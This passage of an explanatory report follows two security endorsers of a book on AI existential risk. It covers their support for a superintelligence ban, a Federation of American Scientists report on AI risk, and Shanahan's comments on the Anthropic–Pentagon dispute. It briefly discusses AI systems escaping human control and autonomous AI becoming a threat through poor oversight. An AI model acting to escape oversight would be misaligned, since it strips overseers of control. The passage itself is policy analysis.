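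The available evidence cannot show whether the endorsements affected the book's reception. They could have persuaded producers to book the authors or officials to read the book, but reviews would not reveal either effect. Finding out would require comparing people who had seen the blurbs with people who had not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers a possible starting point. It surveyed people before and after a talk about the book at Harvard, and afterwards the median estimate among 89 participants was a 70% chance of existential risk from advanced AI. But the participants had chosen to attend, and the survey cannot separate the endorsers' influence from that of the argument.

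### What Wolfsthal and Shanahan did next

Wolfsthal moved closer to the book's demand by signing a statement that the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and strong public support for it. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Both had held higher office than any of the book's five main security endorsers. In a comment included in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Wolfsthal said that such a technology "must not be unleashed" until developers know it cannot escape human control. He also rejected dividing the debate into doomers and optimists, and hoped that people would enjoy the benefits of AGI.

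The project he had worked on took a more conventional approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which appeared after he had left his post but includes thanks for his leadership, estimates risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. For most dangers, the threat is a hostile actor and the vulnerability is a weakness the actor exploits. With very autonomous AI, the two can merge, because poor oversight may turn the system itself into a threat. The report treats loss of control as a serious possibility but not as inevitable. It recommends ordinary guardrails: better testing, stronger security for AI models, incident reporting and preparation for failures.

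Shanahan's later work has mostly concerned AI that is too unreliable rather than too powerful. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for refusing to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Shanahan calling the company's limits "reasonable" and language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings". Shanahan noted that people might expect him to side with the Pentagon, since Google had withdrawn from Project Maven after staff protests, but he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he'd had for Google.

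He has also taken part in unofficial US-China talks about AI, which he discussed on a podcast described in CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026). Any worldwide halt would need China's agreement, so this experience is more relevant to the book's proposal than his views on weapons are.

Shanahan's blurb resurfaced during the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute. The AI critic Gary Marcus reposted Shanahan's remarks about autonomous weapons in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Below them, what appears to be a reader's comment quotes his endorsement of the book as "perceptive". The comment uses the full version of the blurb, including the sentence missing from the short one.
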